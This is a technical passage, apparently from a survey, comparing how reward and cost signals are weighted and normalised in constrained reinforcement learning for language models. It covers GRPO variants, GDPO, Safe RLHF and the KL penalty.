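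λ is an exchange rate, the number of units of reward that offset one unit of cost. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the best policy within the cost limit stays the same, but the λ that produces it is ten times as large. Stooke and colleagues point out that every setting of the rule that moves λ must then grow tenfold too. At the earlier example's pace of 0.35 per round, λ reaches a value of 2 in about six rounds, but a value of 20 takes nearly sixty, and the policy breaks its limit in the meantime. The balance can also shift within a single run, because the sizes of reward and cost change as the policy learns.

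Their remedy multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths:

β = ‖g_R‖ / ‖g_C‖

The policy then follows (1 − u)g_R − uβg_C, where u is λ/(1 + λ) as before. Since βg_C is exactly as long as g_R, the reward and cost terms have equal length at λ = 1, whatever units reward and cost are measured in. Stooke and colleagues tested this on PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 with all other settings unchanged. The three runs behaved very differently without β, and at the largest scale λ had still not risen to its steady value when training ended. Adding β made reward, cost and λ follow nearly the same course at all three scales.

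The ratio β changes the meaning of λ, however. At the best policy on the limit, g_R is a multiple of g_C, so βg_C equals g_R. The update is therefore zero only if λ is 1. An adaptive λ can find that value. With λ fixed at 0.5, the balanced cost term is always half as long as the reward gradient and can't cancel it, so with exact gradients the policy would keep moving towards more reward regardless of cost. Sampling noise weakens this effect. When it dominates both measured lengths, β is nearly constant and λ acts as an ordinary weight again. The problem is still a reason for caution about sweeps over fixed weights that use β, such as the one by Spoor and colleagues.

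Stooke and colleagues suggest that normalising the rewards and costs themselves might work as well. Many programs that train language models already do this.

### GRPO

PPO needs a critic to compute advantages, and for a language model the critic is often a second large network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without one. It samples a group of G answers to the same prompt, scores them, and gives answer i the advantage

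A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group. All the words of an answer share its advantage, and the update uses PPO's clipped objective. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the others, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Rewards of 100 and 0 would give the same advantages. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the policy.

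Weight-then-standardise combines each answer's reward R and cost C into S = R − λC, then standardises S within the group. Standardise-then-weight standardises R and C separately, giving scores Z_R and Z_C that each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then combines them as Z_R − λZ_C. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for training under safety constraints and argues for standardising first.

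### The effective weights

To see how the orders differ, write each signal in terms of its standardised score. The reward's deviation from the group mean is σ_R Z_R, where σ_R is its standard deviation, and the cost's deviation is σ_C Z_C. The deviation of S is therefore σ_R Z_R − λσ_C Z_C. Dividing by the standard deviation of S, written σ_S, gives the advantage under weight-then-standardise:

A = (σ_R/σ_S) Z_R − (λσ_C/σ_S) Z_C

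where σ_S² = σ_R² + λ²σ_C² − 2λ·Cov(R, C). Girgis and colleagues call the factors in front of the standardised scores effective weights. Suppose reward and cost are uncorrelated, with σ_R = 0.5 and σ_C = 0.1. The table compares the two orders, measuring the size of the advantages by their standard deviation within the group:

| λ | Weights on Z_R and Z_C, weighting first | Size | Weights on Z_R and Z_C, standardising first | Size |
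|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 and 0.20 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 | 1 and 5 | 5.10 |
| 10 | 0.45 and 0.89 | 1 | 1 and 10 | 10.05 |

With weight-then-standardise, a larger λ increases the cost's share of the advantages but leaves their scale at 1. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ has no effect, because it divides S and σ_S by the same number. With standardise-then-weight, the scale grows almost in proportion to λ, so the objective again has to be divided by 1 + λ or normalised in a similar way. For example, Girgis and colleagues use softmax multipliers, which add up to one.

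Summing the reward and cost before standardising gives an advantage of (R − λC) minus its mean, all divided by σ_S, so in the original units one unit of cost still offsets exactly λ units of reward. At λ = 1 the cost gets only a fifth of the reward's effective weight, but that weight applies to standardised scores and doesn't distort the trade-off between the raw signals. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo et al., 2026) likewise says that weights meant for the raw signals should be applied by summing first. Standardising first makes one unit of cost offset λσ_R/σ_C units of reward, which is 5λ in the example.

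The order of weighting and standardising can reverse the direction of an update. For example, suppose λ = 1 and an answer's reward is 0.2 above the group average while its cost is 0.1 above average. Weighting before standardising makes the answer more likely, because 0.2 − 0.1 is positive. Standardising first, with standard deviations of 0.5 for reward and 0.1 for cost, gives the answer an advantage of 0.2/0.5 − 0.1/0.1 = −0.6 and makes it less likely.

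### Why weighting first can still go wrong

Within one group, then, weight-then-standardise keeps the designer's trade-off. A batch contains many groups, though, and each has its own σ_S.

Suppose all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward but differ in cost. S then deviates from its mean by −λσ_C Z_C and has a standard deviation of λσ_C. Dividing the deviation by the standard deviation cancels λ and gives an advantage of −Z_C, so a penalty weight of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 100. Similarly, if the answers all have the same cost but differ in reward, the advantage is Z_R, however small the weight on the reward.

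*Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a case of this in the training of reasoning models. A small discount for each token of reasoning makes longer answers score slightly lower. When all the answers to a prompt are correct, their scores differ only by this discount, and dividing by the standard deviation turns those tiny differences into full-size advantages. Such advantages are also unreliable, because dividing by the group's standard deviation raises a lower bound on the variance of the gradient estimate in inverse proportion to the reward's variance, according to *RAGEN-2* (2026).

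Less extreme groups show the same effect. Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 on both prompts in a batch, but only the second prompt's answers differ in cost, also with a standard deviation of 0.5. On the first prompt, the program multiplies reward differences by 2 at every λ. On the second, raising λ from 1 to 9 cuts the factor on reward differences from 1.41 to 0.22, but increases the factor on cost differences only from 1.41 to 1.99, and that factor can never exceed 2. If most prompts are harmless, like the first, learning from the reward continues at nearly full strength however large λ becomes.

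Girgis and colleagues analyse the problem by differentiating the gradient estimate with respect to the multipliers. For a single cost and a reward weight of 1, let N_R and N_C be the group's unstandardised gradient estimates for reward and cost, and let D = N_R − λN_C. Under weight-then-standardise, the estimate is g = D/σ_S, and its sensitivity to λ is

∂g/∂λ = −N_C/σ_S + (D/σ_S³) · Cov(S, C)

The first term is the intended effect, a stronger push against cost. The second arises because λ also changes the denominator. With several constraints, changing any one multiplier rescales the contributions of the reward and all the other constraints. Under standardise-then-weight, the sensitivity is −N_C/σ_C, which doesn't depend on λ. The full theorem covers softmax multipliers, which add another link between the signals because raising one weight lowers the rest.

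Girgis and colleagues conclude that weighting before normalising lets one multiplier alter the balance between the other signals. This happens only when the program averages over groups whose denominators change differently with λ. Within one group, the second term points along D, the current update, so it changes only the update's length, and σ_S cancels from the ratio of any two weights.

### Constrained GRPO in a grid, a car and a maths test

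Girgis and colleagues first tested the two orders in a 10-by-10 grid. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. It incurred one cost for stepping on lava, which covered a fifth of the squares, and another when its battery fell below 10 percent. Each cost was limited to 1 percent. With weight-then-standardise, both costs fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the learned multipliers were small. With standardise-then-weight, the costs rose towards their limits, and training was more consistent across the five runs.

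A second test used fixed weights. When the program weighted first, a lava weight of 0.01 was enough to bring lava visits close to their minimum. When it standardised first, the weight controlled lava visits more gradually, and more agents reached the goal. This may be because only the costs vary in many groups. The goal reward is all or nothing, so early in training many groups of eight episodes contain no success, and later many contain only successes. In both cases the costs alone determine the advantages, and the size of the lava weight hardly matters.

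For the driving test, Girgis and colleagues trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on NAVSIM, a benchmark in which a planner proposes a car's path for the next four seconds. The reward covered progress and comfort. Three constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99 percent of scenes. The benchmark's overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is zero for any scene with a serious violation:

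| Method | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | Stayed on drivable area, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.789 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.891 |
| Constrained GRPO, weighting first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.887 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardising first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.928 |

Standardising before weighting worked better than weighting before standardising on both kinds of scene. When weighting came first, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the policy never reached the target and kept increasing its progress along the route. The likely reason is again that only one signal varies in some groups. When all the proposed paths in a group stay on the road, progress gets full-size advantages even if its weight is close to zero.

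PPO-Lagrangian did better than either version of Constrained GRPO on the synthetic scenes, where the car starts in a bad position and has to recover. It also avoided at-fault collisions in 98.6 percent of real scenes, compared with 95.7 percent for standardise-then-weight, although it made less progress. PPO-Lagrangian needs a critic, but it doesn't standardise within small groups.

The maths test used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints covered correctness, format and whether the answer was a whole number. The table gives the share of correct answers for three sizes of the same model family:

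| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Average length at 7 billion (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.604 | 0.642 | 0.891 | 328 |
| Constrained GRPO, weighting first | 0.640 | 0.751 | 0.731 | 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardising first | 0.712 | 0.802 | 0.887 | 257 |

Weighting before normalising made the largest model's answers very short and less often correct. This fits the same explanation, since a strong model answers many problems correctly every time, which leaves only length to learn from. PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate than Constrained GRPO with 7 billion parameters but clearly worse at the smaller sizes.

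These comparisons also changed the scale of the advantages. With softmax multipliers and four uncorrelated signals weighted equally at 0.25, the advantages have a standard deviation of 0.5 if the signals are standardised before weighting, and 1 if the weighted sum is standardised afterwards. Adam cancels most of a constant factor like this. But the driving runs also penalised the policy for moving away from its starting point, and that penalty counts twice as much when the advantages are half as large. Some of the gain could therefore come from a stronger pull towards the starting policy.

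### MO-GRPO and signals with different variances

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed standardising rewards before combining them, for training with several rewards and no constraint. The paper measures a reward's influence by its correlation with the final advantage. For uncorrelated rewards under ordinary GRPO, this correlation is σ_i/σ, the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. Two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy mostly learns from the second. MO-GRPO standardises each of the K rewards within the group and adds the results. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards.

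Multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, does not change its standardised scores. Standardising before weighting therefore also solves the problem of units that Stooke and colleagues addressed with β.

Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised a small Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. Readability rose partly because the model left text in English, which contains none of the difficult Japanese words that the readability formula penalises. MO-GRPO reached 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A language model judge rated MO-GRPO's translations better than the untrained model's in 69 percent of cases, and GRPO's better than the untrained model's in 36 percent.

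Ichihara and colleagues closed most of the gap between GRPO and MO-GRPO in translation into Chinese by adding a large penalty for the wrong language to the reward. Before the change, 69 percent of GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 6 percent of MO-GRPO's. With the penalty, GRPO's share fell to 1 percent, and the judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for MO-GRPO.

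In a third test the two rewards conflicted, because one favoured long answers and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both objectives matter. It may also show a weakness, because nearly opposite standardised scores cancel when added with equal weights, so the policy learns very little. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights suit objectives of equal importance and can be a problem for pairs such as safety and style.

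### GDPO and the final batch normalisation

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same order but add a step. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, works as follows:

1. Standardise each reward within its group.
2. Multiply the standardised scores by their weights and add them up.
3. Standardise the sums over the whole batch of prompts.

Each group's sums already average zero, so the last step only divides them all by the batch's standard deviation. This keeps the overall scale the same regardless of the number of rewards or the size of their weights. If a reward and a cost are uncorrelated and both vary in every group, the step divides Z_R − λZ_C by √(1 + λ²). At λ = 9, the reward and cost weights become 0.11 and 0.99, and dividing by 1 + λ beforehand would not change them. Because all groups share the divisor, λ also keeps its effect in groups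 where only the reward or only the cost varies. Liu and colleagues report that training sometimes failed without this step.

The divisor depends on how many groups contain differences in reward. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that, for a single reward, if only M of the batch's B groups contain such differences, the last step multiplies their advantages by √(B/M). With 128 of 512 groups, the factor is 2. Late in training, when most prompts have become easy, the few informative groups thus get larger advantages, and the batch keeps its overall scale even though it contains less information.

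Liu and colleagues argue for standardising first mainly because GRPO gives the same advantages to different outcomes. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1. GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. In the second case, GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 before the batch step. In another of their examples, three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so all the totals are equal and GRPO's advantages are zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO's would not be zero, but this is wrong at equal weights, because the standardised scores on the two rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

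*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026) proves a more general statement for training on image captions. If the rest of the group stays the same, GRPO's advantage for an answer depends only on its total reward, so the method can't distinguish between different mixes of rewards with the same total. This isn't a fault if the designer chose λ deliberately, because two answers with the same R − λC are then equally good, and a method that prefers one of them is following a different trade-off.

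GDPO usually did better than GRPO in Liu and colleagues' experiments. On a test of tool use, averaged over five runs, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent and its rate of correctly formatted output from 76.3 to 80.7 percent. The mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and staying under 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition problems, a model of the same size got 29.4 percent right with GDPO and 23.1 percent with GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO. Results were closer for larger models, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on a few benchmarks.

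Other groups have since adopted the method. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used it to train language models that produce several tokens at once, with rewards for accuracy and speed, and found that training was noisier and slower without the separate standardising. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy gain of 2 percent over GRPO on questions about images.

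### When the weights still don't work

Standardising rewards before weighting them does not guarantee that the weights will have the effect a designer expects. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Reducing it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the constraint. They attribute this to the rewards' differing difficulty, since a model tends to maximise the easier reward first whatever its weight. Changes in the weight had more predictable effects when they granted the length reward only to correct answers, but this changes the objective rather than fixing the weights.

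Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, offer another explanation. They measure a signal's strength by the sum of its squared standardised scores over a batch. Every group in which the signal varies contributes the same amount, G − 1, so the total is proportional to the share of such groups. For an event with probability p, that share is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

An event with a probability of 50 percent varies within 99 percent of groups of eight, but one with a probability of 1 percent varies within only 8 percent of them. DARA gives rarely varying signals more weight. The weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the share of groups in which the signal varies, up to a maximum. On tool use, the model learned the required format in 14 or 15 steps with DARA, 19 with GDPO and 34 with GRPO. DARA's final accuracy was similar to GDPO's.

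DARA's correction needs care when the signal is a safety cost. The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so a behaviour the model has barely begun to learn gets the same correction as one it has almost mastered. Violations that have become rare because training succeeded would get extra weight beyond what λ specifies.

Correlation between signals also affects the mix. If two rewards usually rise together, their sum counts what they have in common twice. Olaleye and colleagues remove this correlation before weighting the rewards, using a matrix transformation called whitening. In tool-use training with three rewards, this raised the average training reward by 3.8 percent over GDPO, but accuracy on new problems was slightly lower. Whitening can also reverse the sign of a weight. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In one of their maths experiments,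 the policy unlearned the required format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In safe reinforcement learning, if λ is 0.3 and safe behaviour usually also earns reward, the same reversal would train the policy to increase cost.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, reports four failed attempts with GDPO and its variants. It attributes the failures to giving several minor signals the same scale as correctness, which dilutes the correctness signal, the most important one. The evidence is limited because one run was unstable and another ran out of memory, but the risk is real wherever a designer adds signals without weighting them.

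### What standardising first does to rare violations

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that standardise-then-weight doesn't preserve the original Lagrangian exactly. Olaleye and colleagues derive what GDPO maximises instead, treating the means and standard deviations as constants. On each prompt x, it divides the weight on every signal by that signal's standard deviation among the answers to x. For a reward weight of 1, the exchange rate on that prompt is therefore

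λ · σ_R(x) / σ_C(x)

Normalising rewards and costs before weighting them changes the trade-off between them from prompt to prompt, because their standard deviations differ between prompts. If the standard deviations were the same everywhere, normalising would only change the units of λ, and an adaptive multiplier would still find the right value. Suppose σ_R is 0.5 on two prompts, while σ_C is 0.5 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The policy then gives up as much as λ units of reward to avoid a unit of cost on the first prompt, and as much as 5λ on the second. A limit on total cost counts a unit of cost the same on both prompts, so the policy could earn more reward at the same total cost by reducing cost slightly on the first and allowing slightly more on the second.

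The exchange rate is highest where violations are rare. Suppose each answer has a cost of 1 if it violates a rule and 0 otherwise. If one answer in a group of G is a violation, the cost has a mean of 1/G and a standard deviation of √(G − 1)/G. The violation's standardised score is then √(G − 1):

| Violations in the group | Score of a violation | Score of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
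| 1 of 8 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| 1 of 64 | 7.9 | −0.1 |
| None | no violation | 0 |

Programs that use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 rather than G, get slightly smaller scores, such as 2.5 for one violation among eight.

Group size therefore affects the effective penalty weight. If violations are so rare that no group contains more than one, standardising multiplies the average cost gradient by G/√(G − 1), which is 3.0 for groups of 8 and 8.1 for groups of 64. Moving from groups of 8 to groups of 64 for more reliable estimates would make the penalty 2.7 times as heavy with λ unchanged. The penalty for each violation also rises as the policy becomes safer. An adaptive λ can offset this on average, but not for each prompt.

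A high score for a single answer can also make learning less stable. If the program that detects violations makes a mistake about one answer in a group of 64, that answer has a score of 7.9, and PPO's clipping acts only after a gradient step has changed the answer's probability. GDPO's batch normalisation doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the average size of the advantages but not the size of each one. If λ is 9, the reward varies in every group of eight, and 2 percent of groups contain a single violation, the batch's standard deviation is about 1.6 and the cost part of a violating answer's advantage is −14.7.

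Groups without a violation provide no information about cost, even if some of their answers almost violated a constraint. With a violation rate of 1 percent, 92 percent of groups of 8 have no violation, compared with 53 percent of groups of 64. Larger groups therefore provide cost information on more prompts, but they also make the penalty heavier. When Zheng and colleagues varied the group size from 4 to 32 with the same total number of answers, larger groups learned a format reward faster.

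Standardising can also remove the penalty weight. If a designer multiplies the cost C by λ before a program standardises each signal, λ cancels, because 5C and C have the same standardised scores. *RVPO* (2026) includes an example in which medical answers are scored against a checklist. The standard version multiplied essential items by 1.0 and optional ones by 0.3 before standardising each item, which cancelled the weights on these yes-or-no scores. Comparing this version with one that applied the weights after standardising gave mixed results, with one run per setting.

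### Keeping the exchange rate constant

One way to avoid these problems is to subtract the group mean and skip the division, as *Learning When to Think* does. The advantages then stay proportional to R − λC on every prompt, so small differences stay small. But λ affects their size again, so the step has to be controlled another way, such as dividing by 1 + λ. Rewards on very different scales may also be hard to learn together. When Liu and colleagues removed the division from GRPO in their tool-use task, the model learned to choose the right tools, but 0 percent of its test outputs were correctly formatted. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so correctness may have outweighed format.

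Another option is to standardise each signal with the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch. All prompts in a batch then have the same exchange rate between reward and cost, and a group with one violation gets no extra weight because of the group's size. The rate still changes during training. If violations become a hundred times rarer, the batch's standard deviation falls to about a tenth and the penalty for each violation becomes about ten times as large.

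Fixed statistics prevent this drift. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a system that samples many answers from the initial model, measures each reward's mean and standard deviation once, and uses those numbers throughout training. This only changes the units, so a given λ corresponds to the same trade-off from the first update to the last. Ichihara and colleagues tried a similar method for translation. It prevented the policy from sacrificing accuracy to readability, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better, which suggests to them that a reasonable scale matters more than standardising within each group. They also found that the statistics differed between kinds of text, which made learning unstable. For a safety cost, if the initial model almost never breaks the rule, the measured standard deviation is small and uncertain, and any error in it rescales the penalty weight for the entire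 run.

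## Reward models, cost models and the KL penalty in language model training

A program can check whether a sum is correct, but it can't as easily measure helpfulness or harm, so developers often train a separate network to predict people's judgements of an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that network's output as the reward and subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from the model that training started with. The KL penalty has its own scale, and changing λ, the weight on the safety penalty, can change how large the KL penalty is relative to the reward.

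### One model for helpfulness and one for harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought the constrained methods of safe reinforcement learning to RLHF. They asked people to compare answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm, and to label each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model R. It gives every answer a score, and it predicts that people will prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

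1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

A response that scores one point higher than another thus has a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Only differences between scores matter here, so the zero point is arbitrary.

The cost model C learns from the harm comparisons in the same way, but its training also uses the safety labels, which push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, so a limit on cost has a clear meaning. The original goal was a cost of at most zero for every answer. Because that is hard to enforce, Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead, to 0 in their first round of training and −3 in the next two.

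### The KL penalty as a third scale

A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. To keep the policy near them, RLHF adds a small reward for each token (a word or part of a word):

−β · log( π_θ(token) / π_ref(token) )

π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. Summed over an answer and averaged, this comes to −β times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference. The KL limits in TRPO and PPO concern the size of one update, whereas this penalty concerns the total distance from the starting point.

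*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the constrained problem with the KL penalty next to the reward: maximise J_R − β·KL while the average cost stays within its limit. The Lagrangian subtracts λJ_C, and dividing all three terms by 1 + λ doesn't change the best policy. Suppose a program divides only the reward and cost:

(J_R − λJ_C)/(1 + λ) − β·KL

Multiplying by 1 + λ gives an objective with the same best policy:

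J_R − λJ_C − β(1 + λ)·KL

If the reward and cost terms are divided by 1 + λ but the KL penalty is not, a KL coefficient of β = 0.1 is equivalent to 0.2 at λ = 1 and 1.0 at λ = 9, relative to a reward weight of 1. The relative weight of an entropy bonus grows in the same way if it is also left out of the division.

The effect on the policy can be large. If β' is the KL coefficient relative to a reward weight of 1, the best policy gives an answer a probability proportional to

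π_ref · exp( (R − λC)/β' )

Suppose two answers are equally safe and equally likely under the reference model, but one scores one point higher for helpfulness. At β' = 0.1, the best policy is 22,000 times as likely to give the more helpful answer as the other. The ratio falls to 148 at β' = 0.2 and to 2.7 at β' = 1.0. A heavier safety weight therefore makes the policy less helpful even on prompts where safety isn't at stake. Training rarely reaches the best policy, but it moves the policy toward it.

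The undivided KL penalty also limits how far raising λ can reduce cost. As λ grows, the best policy approaches π_ref · exp(−C/β), which still depends on the reference policy. If the average cost of that policy is over the limit, no value of λ will satisfy the constraint, and an adaptive λ will keep increasing. This problem is unlikely at β = 0.1, where one extra point of cost makes an answer 22,000 times less likely, but it could matter with a larger β.

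Leaving the KL penalty undivided may still be sensible, because it stops a large λ from pushing the policy to produce text that the cost model can't score reliably. But λ then controls both the weight on harm and the policy's distance from the reference model.

### How Safe RLHF splits the penalty

Dai and colleagues divide by 1 + λ, but first they put half of the KL penalty into the reward and half into the cost:

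reward: R − (β/2)·KL

cost: C + (β/2)·KL

Subtracting λ times the second line from the first gives

R − λC − (β/2)(1 + λ)·KL

The division then cancels the factor 1 + λ, so the KL penalty has a coefficient of β/2 in every update. The result is the same as leaving the penalty outside the division with half the usual coefficient. Relative to a reward weight of 1 and with β = 0.1, the three arrangements compare as follows:

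| λ | All three terms divided | KL penalty left undivided | Safe RLHF's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Dai and colleagues used a β of 0.1 throughout. Relative to the reward, the KL penalty has this strength only at λ = 1, the starting value in the first and third rounds. At λ = 9, it is five times as strong. The reference in the first round was Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful answers to 53 percent of the test prompts, so the stronger penalty partly offset the increased safety weight by keeping the policy close to that model. Each later round used the previous round's final model as its reference.

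The split also creates a small mismatch between the policy update and the λ update. The policy is trained as if the limit applied to C + (β/2)·KL, while the λ update uses only the average of C. With β/2 = 0.05, a KL divergence of 10 adds 0.5 to the cost in the policy update.

Dai and colleagues add a fourth term, an ordinary training loss on example answers, to preserve the model's general abilities. Its coefficient is 8, 2 and 1 in the three rounds. This term is also outside the division, so it too counts five times as much relative to the reward at λ = 9 as at λ = 1.

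Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper should also check the clipping. The printed cost term uses PPO's minimum where a cost needs a maximum, so following the formula literally would clip on the wrong side.

### The multiplier and the results

Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

Here α is the learning rate for λ, 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 afterwards. The logarithm keeps λ positive, and the extra factor of λ makes a large multiplier change much faster than a small one. If λ starts at 1, α is 0.04 and the policy stays one point over the limit, λ reaches 4.4 after 20 updates, 18 after 25 and 176 after 27. In practice the cost should fall before then, but the rule sets no upper bound on λ.

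Dai and colleagues compared this adaptive weight with seven fixed ones: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged the resulting models against Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced them better but still did worse than Safe RLHF on the two together.

This comparison favours an adaptive weight, but the runs may have differed in other ways. The fixed-weight runs used the reward R − νC, without division, where ν is the fixed weight. If they also used the ordinary KL penalty with β = 0.1, their KL penalty at ν = 100 was about a fiftieth of what Safe RLHF would apply at λ = 100. Some of the bad results at high weights could therefore come from policies that drifted too far from the reference.

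After three rounds, people judged 2.45 percent of the answers harmful, down from 53.08 percent, and rated the model as more helpful. Between rounds, Dai and colleagues collected new comparisons and, from the second round, wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. These figures therefore measure the effect of the whole procedure, not of the multiplier alone.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) uses the same loss, including the factor 1/(1 + λ). Summaries of the method don't always include such details. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), for example, gives the Lagrangian of reward and cost and mentions the KL penalty only afterwards, as a separate safeguard. A programmer working from such a summary could put the KL penalty in any of the table's three columns.

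### Multipliers with a fixed total

In Safe RLHF, a policy that breaks its constraint is held more tightly relative to the reward. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, chose an arrangement that does the reverse. In two of their methods, staying near the reference is the main objective, and the other rewards are constraints with targets to reach. For N constraints, the policy learns from the combined advantage

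(N − Σ_k s(μ_k)) · A_0 + Σ_k s(μ_k) · A_k

A_0 is the advantage for staying near the reference, A_k is the advantage for constraint k, and s is the sigmoid, which turns the adjustable number μ_k into a weight between 0 and 1. The weights always add up to N. With one constraint they are 1 − s and s, the same form as the weights 1 − u and u that result from dividing by 1 + λ.

Suppose there are two constraints. While the policy is well short of both targets, each constraint might have a weight of 0.9, which leaves 0.2 for the KL term. Once the policy has passed both targets, the constraint weights might fall to 0.1 each, which leaves 1.8 for the KL term. The weights total 2 in both cases, so the scale of the objective stays steady, but the KL term goes from about a fifth of each constraint's weight to 18 times as much. The KL term therefore restrains the policy only weakly until it reaches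 its targets, then pulls it back more strongly towards the reference.

Moskovitz and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap between the model's reply and a human reply, and the other depended on whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. Neither was a safety cost. They wanted to prevent overoptimisation, in which the text eventually gets worse as the reward rises. They measured quality with an average of six other text metrics, found the reward levels at which quality peaked, and used those levels as targets.

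Over five runs each, the two methods that used the KL term as the main objective scored higher than ordinary PPO, whose fixed weights came from a search over ten runs. In a test with three times as much training, the better of the two was also more stable than PPO. Raising the targets by 10 percent made the results worse. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that when targets are too high, the KL term does not affect training, which pushes the rewards past the point where they are useful. A safety limit that the policy can't meet would have the same effect in such a system.

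The better method required the policy to hit its targets exactly, so it allowed negative weights by replacing the sigmoid with a function that ranges from −1 to 1. With two constraints, the weights can then be 4, −1 and −1. They still add up to 2, but a fixed total limits the step size only if no weight is negative. Here the absolute values add up to 6, so the combined gradient could be up to three times as long as the sigmoid version allows.

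Bounding the multipliers didn't always make training stable. A third constrained method also had bounded multipliers but did worse, and in one run its multipliers swung between extremes. Moskovitz and colleagues say the bounds improved performance, but their main comparisons are between objectives, so the size of that improvement is unclear. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the approach as a baseline, with a single learned reward model as the constraint.

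The ordinary PPO baseline uses an adaptive β to control the distance from the reference, similar to the one Schulman and colleagues tried for single updates. Such a rule would eventually undo the effect of λ on the KL penalty, because the designer sets a target distance instead of a fixed coefficient. The rule in this study changes β by at most 20 percent times its own learning rate per update. With a learning rate of 0.1, offsetting the fivefold increase between λ = 1 and λ = 9 would take about 80 updates.

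### A cap on λ in Safe RLHF-V

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended Safe RLHF to models that answer questions about images. They found training much less stable than with text alone and report that the plain multiplier update could make the model collapse. To prevent this, they use a cap they call a budget bound, which moves λ back into the range from 0 to ν_max whenever an update takes it outside.

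During training, λ rose quickly to the cap and stayed there while the model was still unsafe, so the cap rather than the update rule determined the penalty weight in this phase. λ then oscillated with the cost and finally fell to zero.

The system also divides by 1 + λ and puts the KL penalty into both reward and cost, which already kept the gradient from growing with λ. If the runs that collapsed used the same division, overly long gradients probably don't fully explain the collapse. Unlike the division, the cap on λ guarantees the reward a minimum share of 1/(1 + ν_max) and limits how far λ has to fall once the model is safe. The cap also stops the KL penalty from growing further relative to the reward. However, the policy may stay over its cost limit if meeting the limit requires a λ above the cap.

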